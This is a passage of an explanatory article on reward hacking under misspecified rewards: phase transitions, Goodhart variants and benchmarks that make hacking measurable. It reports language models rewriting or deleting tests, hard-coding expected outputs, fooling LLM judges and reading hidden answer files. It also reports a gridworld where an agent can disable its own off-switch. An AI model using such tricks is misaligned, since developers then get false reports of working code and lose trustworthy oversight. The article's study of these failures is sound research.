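# Phase transitions under misspecified rewards, and the detection of policies that game them

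## Proxy reward, true reward and what is meant by a phase transition

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, which in current systems is nearly always a neural network. In a language model, the actions are pieces of text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and a training run may include millions of them.

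The method works only as well as the reward measures what the designer wants. A system trained on a flawed reward can get better at the real task for a while, then switch to exploiting the flaw after slightly more training or with a slightly larger network. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported several such switches in simulated environments and called them phase transitions.

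### Watch time as a stand-in for satisfaction

Video recommendation shows why designers train on something other than their goal. YouTube gives long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the two aims of its recommendation system. Nothing records satisfaction while a video plays, so the company has to use what it can log. It first favoured videos that drew clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, reasoning that people who watched more were happier with what they had found.

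Watch time is also flawed. In a later account of the system, YouTube concedes that some minutes are worth less than others, since people stay up late watching videos they would rather have skipped. It now asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time they spend on videos rated four or five. YouTube writes only that it did not want viewers to regret what they had watched, but Pan and colleagues, who use the same example, blame the emphasis on watch time for harming user satisfaction.

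There are too few star ratings to train on directly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) reports that satisfaction surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than logs of what people click and watch. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the same shortage in a recommender built around the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" YouTube fills the gap with a machine learning model that predicts the rating each viewer would have given, and it checks the predictions against real ratings kept out of the model's training. The improved measure is therefore still a proxy, since it predicts how viewers would answer a survey about their satisfaction.

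In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the rule that picks the next video, and a rollout is one viewing session. Minutes watched are the proxy reward, the measurable score the designer uses to train the policy. Satisfaction is the true reward, the score for what the designer wants. Training never uses the true reward, and researchers who can measure it use it only to evaluate the policy.

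A crude policy can raise watch time only by offering people videos they like, so proxy and true reward rise together. A more refined policy can raise it in other ways. In a September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, a marketing news site, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, described a viewer sitting through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. A policy that learned to favour such videos would increase watch time but reduce satisfaction.

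### Misspecification, hacking and overoptimisation

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as a proxy's failure to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. Watch time is misspecified if it ranks even one video that stretches out its content above a good short one. Almost every practical proxy misranks some outcomes, and the errors that matter are those that optimisation can exploit.

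Reward hacking is when a policy earns proxy reward by exploiting such a failure instead of doing the intended task. A misspecified reward can go unhacked for years if no policy trained on it is good enough to find the flaw. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter formal definition, by Joar Skalse and others, under which hacking requires that optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. In experiments on language models, researchers often count individual rollouts instead, so an attempt at a programming task that tampers with the tests is a hack regardless of how the average quality of the code changes. The hack rate is the share of rollouts that hack.

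*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes the usual pattern, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as training increases the proxy reward. Overoptimisation is the stage of training after the true reward peaks.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models overoptimisation with a content recommender. The designer cares about advertising revenue (from clicks or watch time), the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. As the recommender optimises the proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls, because the viewer's attention is finite and the optimiser increases revenue and engagement by reducing diversity and community well-being. The state of the world changes continuously in this model, so total value cannot jump, which shows that overoptimisation can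 happen without a phase transition.

How far past the peak a system goes depends on what Pan and colleagues call optimisation power, the range of policies that the agent can in effect search. They treat it as determined by model size, length of training, how finely the agent can control its actions, and how well it can observe its surroundings. A self-driving car that corrects its course every millisecond has more optimisation power than one that corrects it every second, even if both use the same network. The term is useful because "capability" tends to suggest model size alone. The quantity is loose, though, since nobody measures it directly and a larger network does not always make a more capable agent.

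### Gradual and sharp declines

Suppose a developer trains five models, each twice the size of the one before, and can measure each model's true reward. If the scores are 60, 70, 72, 68 and 61, the developer can see the decline at the fourth model and go back to the third with little lost. If they are 60, 70, 76, 80 and 25, every result before the last is a reason to continue. The proxy reward may climb steadily in both cases, so a developer who sees only the proxy cannot tell them apart.

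Sharp declines worry people more because much of the planning in machine learning relies on extrapolating from small models, or from early checkpoints of a large one (copies saved partway through training). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that abrupt changes undermine both kinds of extrapolation. If a small increase in scale or training time can produce a new behaviour, tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model, and trends fitted to small models give limited insight into large ones. Pan and colleagues draw the same lesson for reward hacking, where the new behaviour comes with a loss of true reward.

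"Phase transition" is a term from physics for a sudden qualitative change in a material, such as water freezing. In the simplest cases, a quantity like density jumps at a definite temperature. Strictly, no finite system can have a phase transition. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains that in a magnet of few atoms the magnetisation passes smoothly through zero as the external field reverses. The change gets steeper as the number of atoms grows, but it becomes a true jump only in an infinite magnet.

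Machine learning uses the phrase more loosely than physics does. It covers any abrupt change in a behaviour or a metric, according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), and Barez and colleagues say they use it broadly, without assuming that the change is discontinuous. Some theorists keep closer to the physics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, treats a sharp transition as a feature of a limit that finite systems only approach. Experiments on reward hacking compare a limited number of finite networks, so they can show at most a steep change between neighbouring points.

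In work on misspecified rewards, a phase transition is a sharp change in behaviour, with a fall in true reward, over a small change in capability or training time. A policy that does the same thing slightly worse has not gone through a phase transition, and neither has one that changes its strategy while its true reward holds steady. "Sharp" has no agreed numerical threshold, and some apparent jumps in machine learning come from the choice of metric.

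A sharp change between models of different sizes is also a different observation from a sharp change within one training run. For the second, researchers can say exactly when hacking took over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, write $H_t$ for the hack rate at training step $t$ and define the onset as the first step at which it reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \ge \tau\}$$

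They set $\tau$ at 0.5, so onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. If the hack rate at five successive steps is 1, 4, 12, 38 and 61 per cent, the onset is the fifth step with this threshold and the third with a threshold of 10 per cent. Onsets from two studies are therefore comparable only if the thresholds match. Onset also doesn't measure how steep the increase is, since a hack rate that rises gradually past one half over thousands of steps has an onset too.

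### KL divergence and GRPO

Much of the research needs a way to express how far training has moved a policy from where it started. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same actions. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a recommender offers comedies and documentaries equally often before training, and comedies nine times in ten afterward. The divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. The divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies in the formula gives a different value, about 0.51. Real policies face many situations, so *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the divergence between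 two policies as an average over the situations that the new one reaches.

KL divergence also serves as a brake. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then trains on that network's score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, observes that such a score is at best a proxy and that training on it therefore needs some restraint. Developers commonly subtract a penalty, so that the policy $\pi$ maximises

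$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage of training and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. With a high price the policy stays close to its original behaviour, and with a low one it can go wherever the proxy leads.

Much recent work on language models uses a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method raises or lowers the probability of each according to how it scored against the others. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Seven fail the tests and score 0, and one passes by rewriting the tests and scores 1. The group's average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above it and each honest failure is 0.125 below (common versions then rescale these differences by the spread of the group's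 scores). The update makes the trick more likely next time. It could not have favoured the trick if no attempt had used it, or if all eight had, because their scores would have tied. A hack can therefore stay rare for a long time in training and then spread quickly once it appears in enough groups.

### Foreseeing the turn and flagging the policy

Developers therefore need to know whether they can predict a phase transition before they reach it, and whether they can detect a policy that is gaming its reward when nobody can observe the true reward.

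A forecast is most useful before training starts, while the developer can still change the model size, learning rate or order of training tasks. Deng and colleagues try to predict when the transition would begin in a planned run without carrying out the run. Rollouts are sampled randomly, and two runs with identical settings can transition at different steps, so they try to predict a spread of likely onsets. Barez and colleagues point out that an ability can appear suddenly in a model's behaviour even though the internal machinery behind it developed gradually, so measuring that machinery might give a warning that behavioural tests do not.

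Detection is harder because the true reward may be available only occasionally, or never, as Pan and colleagues note of traffic control and epidemic response. They propose giving the detector a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. An anomaly detector then scores how suspect an unfamiliar policy is, for instance by how differently it acts from the trusted one in the same situations. A policy that is truly better also acts differently, so the detector has to distinguish improvements from other changes.

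The usual measure of a detector's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. With three gaming policies and four honest ones, there are twelve pairs to compare, and a detector that orders nine of them correctly has an AUROC of 75 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and perfect separation gives 100. The AUROC does not depend on how common the bad cases are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms where gaming is rare.

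## Three ways a reward can be wrong, and other classifications

Researchers classify flawed rewards by how the proxy's formula differs from the true reward's, by how optimisation breaks the link between the proxy and the true reward, and by which part of the scoring system a policy attacks. The most useful classification for a developer would separate flaws that lead to a gradual decline in true reward from those that lead to a sudden one.

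### Misweighting, ontological and scope errors

Designers often write a reward as a weighted sum of things they can measure:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

In a traffic simulator, $f_1$ might be commute time and $f_2$ the number of lane changes, both with negative weights. Pan and colleagues name three ways a proxy can differ from the true reward.

A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. One of the paper's traffic proxies penalises lane changes too lightly, so it wrongly favours a car that weaves between lanes to save a few seconds.

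In an ontological error, the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to measure the same concept. Congestion, for example, can be measured by commute time or by average speed, and the two usually agree. But nine cars at 60 km/h and one stuck on the slip road have a higher average speed than ten cars at 50 km/h, even though the stuck car never finishes its commute. In a simulator of patients with diabetes, the proxy measures the health risk from the patient's blood sugar, while the true reward counts the cost of treatment.

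A reward with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a proxy that records speed only near a motorway merge misses any queue that forms farther back.

Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies in four simulators (road traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing) and trained agents of varying capability on each. The table shows where more capable agents earned less true reward, and where that loss was a sharp transition.

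| Type | Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Misweighting | Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Misweighting | Epidemic | Too small a penalty on health cost | No | No |
| Misweighting | Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
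| Ontological | Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological | Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological | Riverraid | An added penalty on shooting | No | No |
| Ontological | Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |
| Scope | Traffic | Speed recorded only near a merge | Yes | Yes |

Misweighting lowered the true reward in one of four cases, ontological errors in three of four, and the scope error in its only case. Sharp transitions occurred in one misweighting case, two ontological cases and the scope case. Nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is milder than the other types. If type made no difference and four of the eight misweighted and ontological proxies failed for unrelated reasons, a split at least as lopsided as three to one would still occur about half the time (in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements).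 The simulator also separates the cases about as well as the type does, since three of the four traffic proxies failed and neither Riverraid proxy did. Pan and colleagues also chose the size of each flaw by hand. A weight can be wrong by one per cent or by a factor of a hundred, so a "no" in the table holds only for the weight they picked and the agents they trained.

Some cases could also be assigned to a different type. The true reward in the epidemic simulator adds up health, economic and political costs, and Pan and colleagues call a proxy that drops the political cost ontological. But dropping a cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the proxy could be an extreme case of misweighting. If we count it that way, sharp transitions occur in two of five misweighted proxies and one of three ontological ones, and misweighting looks like the more abrupt type. The Riverraid proxy with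 the added shooting penalty puts a weight on something the true reward ignores. If we count that as misweighting too, the figures become two of six and one of two, and the ontological type looks more abrupt again. Even the scope error can be described as misweighting, with a weight of zero on every stretch of road except the merge.

Omission is still worth treating separately. An agent that receives a small penalty for each unit of damage has some reason to stop when further damage gains it little, but with no penalty, only the limits of the world stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this case in their recommender model, and they call a reward incomplete when it doesn't fully describe what matters. The repair also differs, because a designer can correct a wrong weight with the data already at hand but has to start measuring a quantity that the reward leaves out.

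### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, identify four ways this happens. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but sees only a measure $M$, and selects the states of the world in which $M$ exceeds some cutoff. Raising the cutoff corresponds to optimising harder.

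The regressional variant needs only noise. If $M$ equals $G$ plus random error, choosing a high $M$ also chooses lucky errors, so the goal falls short of what the measure promised. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the size of the shortfall. For a normally distributed goal and error, each extra point of $M$ brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

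points of $G$, or half a point if the variances are equal. This fraction is always positive, so more optimisation always helps a little, and noise of this kind cannot by itself make the true reward peak and fall. The result depends on errors that are rarely large. As *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows, an error with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's makes the goal and the measure negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

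The extremal variant arises when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. It comes in two forms. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that works well enough over the range people have observed. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and then goes on rewarding length past the point where it helps. In a change in regime, the relationship itself differs on either side of a boundary $a$:

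$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

With $a = 80$, $x = 0$ and $y = -60$, the goal is 80 when the measure is 80 but only 25 when the measure is 85. A designer who had seen only measures up to 80 would have described the relationship exactly over that range and had no warning of the drop.

In the causal variant, raising the measure breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching them anything. The adversarial variant involves another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant count the cobra effect as adversarial. It is named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

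Reinforcement learning resembles the bounty because the designer rewards the policy according to a proxy. On that reading, almost every reward hack would be adversarial. Gao and colleagues use "adversarial" more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they considered their own models too weak to do this. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use and questions whether Goodhart had the regressional variant in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the variants often occur together and that an adversary may work through any of the other mechanisms.

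A designer who could write down both the proxy and the true reward could tell before training whether the error was one of misweighting, ontology or scope. The Goodhart variant depends on what the trained policy does. The proxy that measures speed near a merge has a scope error from the start, but it becomes a case of causal Goodhart only if the agent finds a way to clear the merge without shortening anyone's journey.

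### Sorting language-model exploits by what they attack

A language model's reward often comes from a test suite or another model's evaluation rather than a weighted sum of measurements, so researchers tend to sort hacks by what they target.

One target is the tests. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the model can write to the files that grade it, and it learns to replace the checks with print statements that always succeed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other known tricks, including deleting tests and exiting early with a success code, but concentrates on agents that search their working copy of a software project for the official fix they are supposed to write.

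A policy can also leave the tests alone and hard-code the examples it can see, by reading the test cases and writing a program that returns the expected outputs without computing anything. This accounted for the large majority of confirmed hacks in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), which audits edits to the test files separately. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 exploits of command-line tasks, classifies 2,243 as programs that pass the tests with no real logic and 1,071 as fabricated outputs. One exploit can belong to several categories. The counts also don't show how often such hacks arise without prompting, because the project began by prompting agents to look for ways past the checks.

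When the grader is another language model, the policy can exploit the grader's biases. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often judges accept worthless answers to mathematics problems. One judge marked a lone "{" as correct on 63 per cent of the problems.

Broader schemes classify these attacks differently. The survey by Wang and colleagues has four levels: surface features such as length and flattery, hidden shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, and the environment of tests, tools and logs. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses six categories and divides similar attacks on a test suite among three of them. It classifies editing a test as evaluation gaming, patching the program that runs the tests as environment exploitation, and overwriting the grading function as reward tampering. Wang and colleagues put both test rewriting and reward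 tampering at the environment level. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) distinguishes 54 kinds of exploit, and about 39 per cent of its examples contain more than one. Modifying tests and targeting specific test cases overlap most often.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses a coarser split, between a flawed reward and an environment that allows too much, and says the boundary is fuzzy. A flawed reward needs new scoring rules, while a loose environment needs bug fixes or tighter permissions. The classification by Pan and colleagues has a gap here, because their nine proxies are all flawed formulas. A policy that rewrites its tests could count as an ontological case, with "the tests pass" standing in for "the code works", but a developer could not tell from that label that the fix is to remove write access.

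### Which classification helps to predict a sudden onset

Of these classifications, only the Goodhart variants come with an argument about how suddenly failures appear. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, proposes that the variants tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation power increases. In the extremal case, behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up, often with little or no warning, because weak optimisation never reaches the region where the proxy fails.

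The prediction is loose. Gao and colleagues attribute the peak and fall in their own experiments mainly to extremal effects, yet the curves they fitted to the decline are smooth. An abrupt drop comes from a change in regime, and a developer who knew where that change occurs would not need the classification. Gao and colleagues also suggest that phase changes might accompany adversarial effects, which they did not test.

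The survey claims that exploits escalate through its four levels, from surface features to the environment, as policies become more capable. Quan and colleagues warn against reading their categories as a scale of severity or sophistication. Neither scheme implies that any kind of exploit starts suddenly, and experiments suggest that the kind of exploit does little to determine its timing. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies one kind, using a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer, and varies how many steps of inference the model needs to use it. A direct hint brought nearly full reward within a few training steps, while hints that required one, two or three steps of inference took progressively longer. Deng and colleagues found that even with the same starting policy, the onset moves when the developer changes the learning rate or the order of tasks.

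Lyu and colleagues replace the label with a measurement. For each of 14 patterns, they multiply how often the starting policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that the policy writes 4 per cent of the time and the judge accepts half the time earns about five rewards per step. One that the policy writes 1 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time earns about two. The pattern with the highest product was the first to take hold in all 12 main runs where hacking began, while the pattern with the highest acceptance rate was first in 6. A higher product also brought earlier onset, in rough proportion, where they define onset as a rise of at least five percentage points in successful exploits at two consecutive evaluations. The evidence comes from one small model that almost never produced the patterns unprompted,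 so the researchers had to plant them in its earlier training.

There is less evidence on how steeply hacking rises after onset. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias in each of eight runs, such as favouring particular words or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six runs, and in five of those the use of the trick rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps of onset. The exception was a bias towards a rigid output format. Outputs in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent of the total, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly for the format, the model succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts, against 95 per cent or more for the other biases. The researchers conclude that a hack spreads only as fast as the model can learn to produce it, though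 the contrast rests on a single slow run.

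## How experiments make the true reward measurable

Since the true reward usually can't be measured, researchers who study reward hacking build settings where it is known by design. In some of these settings, they can label each rollout as a hack or not. In others, they can tell only that the proxy rose while the true reward fell.

### Simulators that keep two scores

Researchers have complete information about a simulated world, so they can compute two scores for the same run and show the agent only one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early suite of such environments, built at DeepMind. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. The proxy is a reward the agent sees, and the true reward is a "performance function" hidden from it.

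In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise around a small track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. Stepping back and forth over one arrow gains 1 point every two steps, or 50 over the 100-step limit, the same as sailing laps. The hidden score counts net progress around the track, so the back-and-forth policy gets almost nothing. In another world, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can step into a bucket that makes all of them look watered. The hidden score counts only the plants that are actually watered. In a third world, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The hidden score deducts the 30 points every time.

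Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each world. In all three of these worlds, both algorithms earned high visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. The networks had only two layers of 100 units, so such experiments need little computing, although getting the agents to maximise even the visible reward took a lot of tuning.

The hidden score is exact, but people wrote it, and it records what happened but not why. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and gave them to language models. One world contains a tile that switches the agent off half the time and a button that disables the tile. A safe agent ignores the button. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41 on the hidden score and about −2 on the visible one. Its transcripts showed that it had mistaken the tile for an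 item to collect, although its scores resembled those of a model that accepts being switched off. A model can also look unsafe because it doesn't know the task. The prompts withheld the goal of each world, and when the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so some of its earlier failure came from not knowing the goal.

The design allows a clean test of capability. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO, and all four learned the back-and-forth trick in the boat race. Before training, the same models scored near the floor on both measures, so training produced the gap between them. The researchers had to stop the largest boat-race runs before they converged because of the cost. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the gridworlds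 and adds text versions set in office work, such as a database migration.

Pan and colleagues took the same approach in more complex traffic, epidemic, Atari and insulin simulators. The true reward is again a formula that people wrote, and a simulator can also contain flaws that nobody planted. For example, some Riverraid agents that were rewarded for surviving without shooting found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game continues.

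### A large reward model in place of people

No formula can score a chatbot's answer to an open question, and collecting enough human judgements to plot the true reward throughout optimisation is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* instead uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models trained on those labels serve as proxies. Overoptimisation is measured as a fall in the gold score, without classifying individual answers as hacks.

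Like any reward model, the gold model has blind spots. It also shares its basic architecture with the proxies, and an answer that both score too highly counts as good. The design may therefore understate the damage that people would see.

### A weak test suite and a full one

For programming, the usual arrangement gives the agent some of the tests and keeps the rest back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the hidden ones combine features that the specification already requires. For a program $c$, the measure of hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

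$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{hidden}}(c)$$

A program that passes every visible test and 55 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 45 percentage points. Each task has a reference program that passes both suites, so a gap cannot be the result of impossible hidden tests.

Some gaps come from cheating. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that looked up the test inputs. But a program also has a gap if the agent tried honestly and failed to make the parts work together, and Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as gaming. They found larger gaps in weaker models and on longer programs, as one would expect if the measure picks up incompetence as well as exploitation. The result for weaker models is the reverse of the usual pattern in the simulators of Pan and colleagues.

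*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked hidden tests against human review. It used 154 hard programming problems and held back 30 per cent of the tests for each, up to ten, as hidden tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, six of Claude Code's submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Only one was a clear hack. Three were heuristics that worked for many inputs but not all, and two were legitimate programs that missed a case. Three other heuristics passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. Hacks can also fail the visible tests, as at least two of Claude Code's three attempts to hard-code answers did, so a study that examines only passing programs would miss them.

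A language model did better as a judge. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, although there were only 12 confirmed cases and people reviewed few unflagged submissions. The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one of several correct outputs. Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine problems and on only one of the 145 sound ones. When an honest program cannot pass, reviewers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a hack.

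Two designs avoid this dispute. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* removes the loophole and scores the response again, so a response is a hack only if it succeeds because of the loophole. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) pairs an arithmetic puzzle, whose answer a few lines of code can check exactly, with a test file that the model can tamper with. A hack passes the test but gets the sum wrong. When the paper moves to ordinary programming problems, it loses that exact check and uses another language model as the judge.

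### An arbitrary planted reward

The cheapest design uses a deliberately meaningless hack. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI training company Prime Intellect secretly rewards a small model for using a word such as "silver" in answers that have nothing to do with silver. A program detects the hack by searching for the word, and one run takes half an hour and costs $0.64.

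The search always correctly detects whether the word is present, but some words turn up without any hacking. In stories about an ancient forest, the untrained model already used "whisper" 84 per cent of the time. An experimenter who had not measured this starting rate could therefore learn little about the effect of training from a rate of 90 per cent. The agent also breaks no rule and tampers with nothing, so the design tests how a rewarded habit spreads but provides little evidence about whether a model would cheat.

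### Hacks that leave a trace

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant more recognisable hacks and record whether an agent uses them. Their testbed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, is built on an open-source collection of text games such as Wordle, sudoku and Battleship. A wrapper around each game adds a mock file system, with commands to list, read, write, move and decrypt files. Every action passes through the wrapper, so a fixed rule can flag a hack as soon as it happens.

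There are four planted hacks. In single-player games, the agent may find and read a file containing the answer, or find and exploit a bug in the game's source code. In Wordle, for example, the buggy code pads a short guess with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can read a file holding the opponent's private instructions, or write to a file that feeds text into what the opponent sees each turn.

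The researchers ran 12 models on 21 games, in sessions of three games with continuous memory, and counted a session as hacked if any of its games contained a hack. On average, models hacked 17 per cent of sessions, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited the bug in 35 per cent of sessions and tampered with the opponent's input in 4 per cent. A model's rate on one hack did not reliably predict its rate on another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of sessions but opened the answer file in only 10 per cent. Each model's bug rate is based on 25 sessions, so a single session changes it by four points.

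In closer tests on five models, the hacking rate depended strongly on the setting. It generally rose as the games got harder, for instance when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. It fell when the prompt forbade hacking, though not to zero, and as the answer file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it.

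To test long sessions, Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier ones. The same two models never hacked here. The other three (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) played 20 sessions each. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before first opening the answer file. Once a model had hacked, it nearly always hacked again in later games, far above the overall hacking rate.

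Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive" and take the repetition as evidence that the hacks are deliberate. Repetition does count against accident, but a model that has found the file remembers its location, so it can hack again with one command instead of a search. Models are also more inclined to look around in some sessions than in others, and those sessions will contain both the first hack and the later ones. Moving the file after the first hack would help to separate these explanations. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so a late first hack in a session is a discovery within one conversation, not a phase transition in training.

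The flag shows for certain what the agent did, but is less reliable evidence that the agent intended to game the reward. The standard Wordle prompt mentions the file system and does not forbid reading it. Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by mistake.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every access. The 2,225 runs cost about $2,500. Hacking started early in these runs, with half of the first hacks coming in the first quarter of the run. They describe the labels as "sound but not complete" because each flag records a real access, but hacks by other routes go undetected. The rates are therefore lower bounds on hacking. Yet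 some flagged runs hardly look like cheating. In one, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

### Certainty against realism

Hack rates can depend more on the design of the experiment than on the model. Roth and colleagues ran the same four models on three benchmarks. On one whose tests contradict the task, so that only a hack can pass, the models hacked 78 to 100 per cent of the time. On EvilGenie they hacked at most 2 per cent of the time. On the tasks with the "admin" folder and no warning, they hacked 23 to 45 per cent of the time. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the "admin" folder tasks and least often on the contradictory tests. Hack rates from one benchmark therefore do not give a general ranking of models.

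Realistic training can also fail to produce reward hacking at all. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in many ways. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Some researchers therefore encourage the behaviour, as Lyu and colleagues did with their planted patterns. *From Rebound to Remedy* uses writable tests to make hacking observable, but concedes that a real developer could remove write access. Encouraging hacking makes its onset easy to study, but also affects when it occurs.

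| Design | Certainty of the label | Realism | Can capability be varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with a hidden score | Exact score, though an accident can earn it | Very low | Yes, by model size and training time |
| Richer simulator with two rewards | Exact, given the researchers' formula | Moderate | Yes, including actions and observations |
| Gold reward model | No better than the gold model | Moderate: ordinary prompts, artificial judge | Yes, for both policy and proxy |
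| Weak and full test suites | Moderate: honest failures look like hacks, and some bad programs pass | High | Yes, by training or by comparing released models |
| Planted word | Certain that the word is there | Very low | Yes, and cheaply, though so far on small models |
| Planted hacks with a trace | Certain for the planted hacks, blind to others | Low for games, high for programming tasks | So far only by comparing released models |

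## Simulator experiments that vary the agent's capability

Pan and colleagues were the first to systematically study how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. More capable agents earned less true reward on five of the study's nine proxies, and the drop was sharp on four of those five.

### The four simulators

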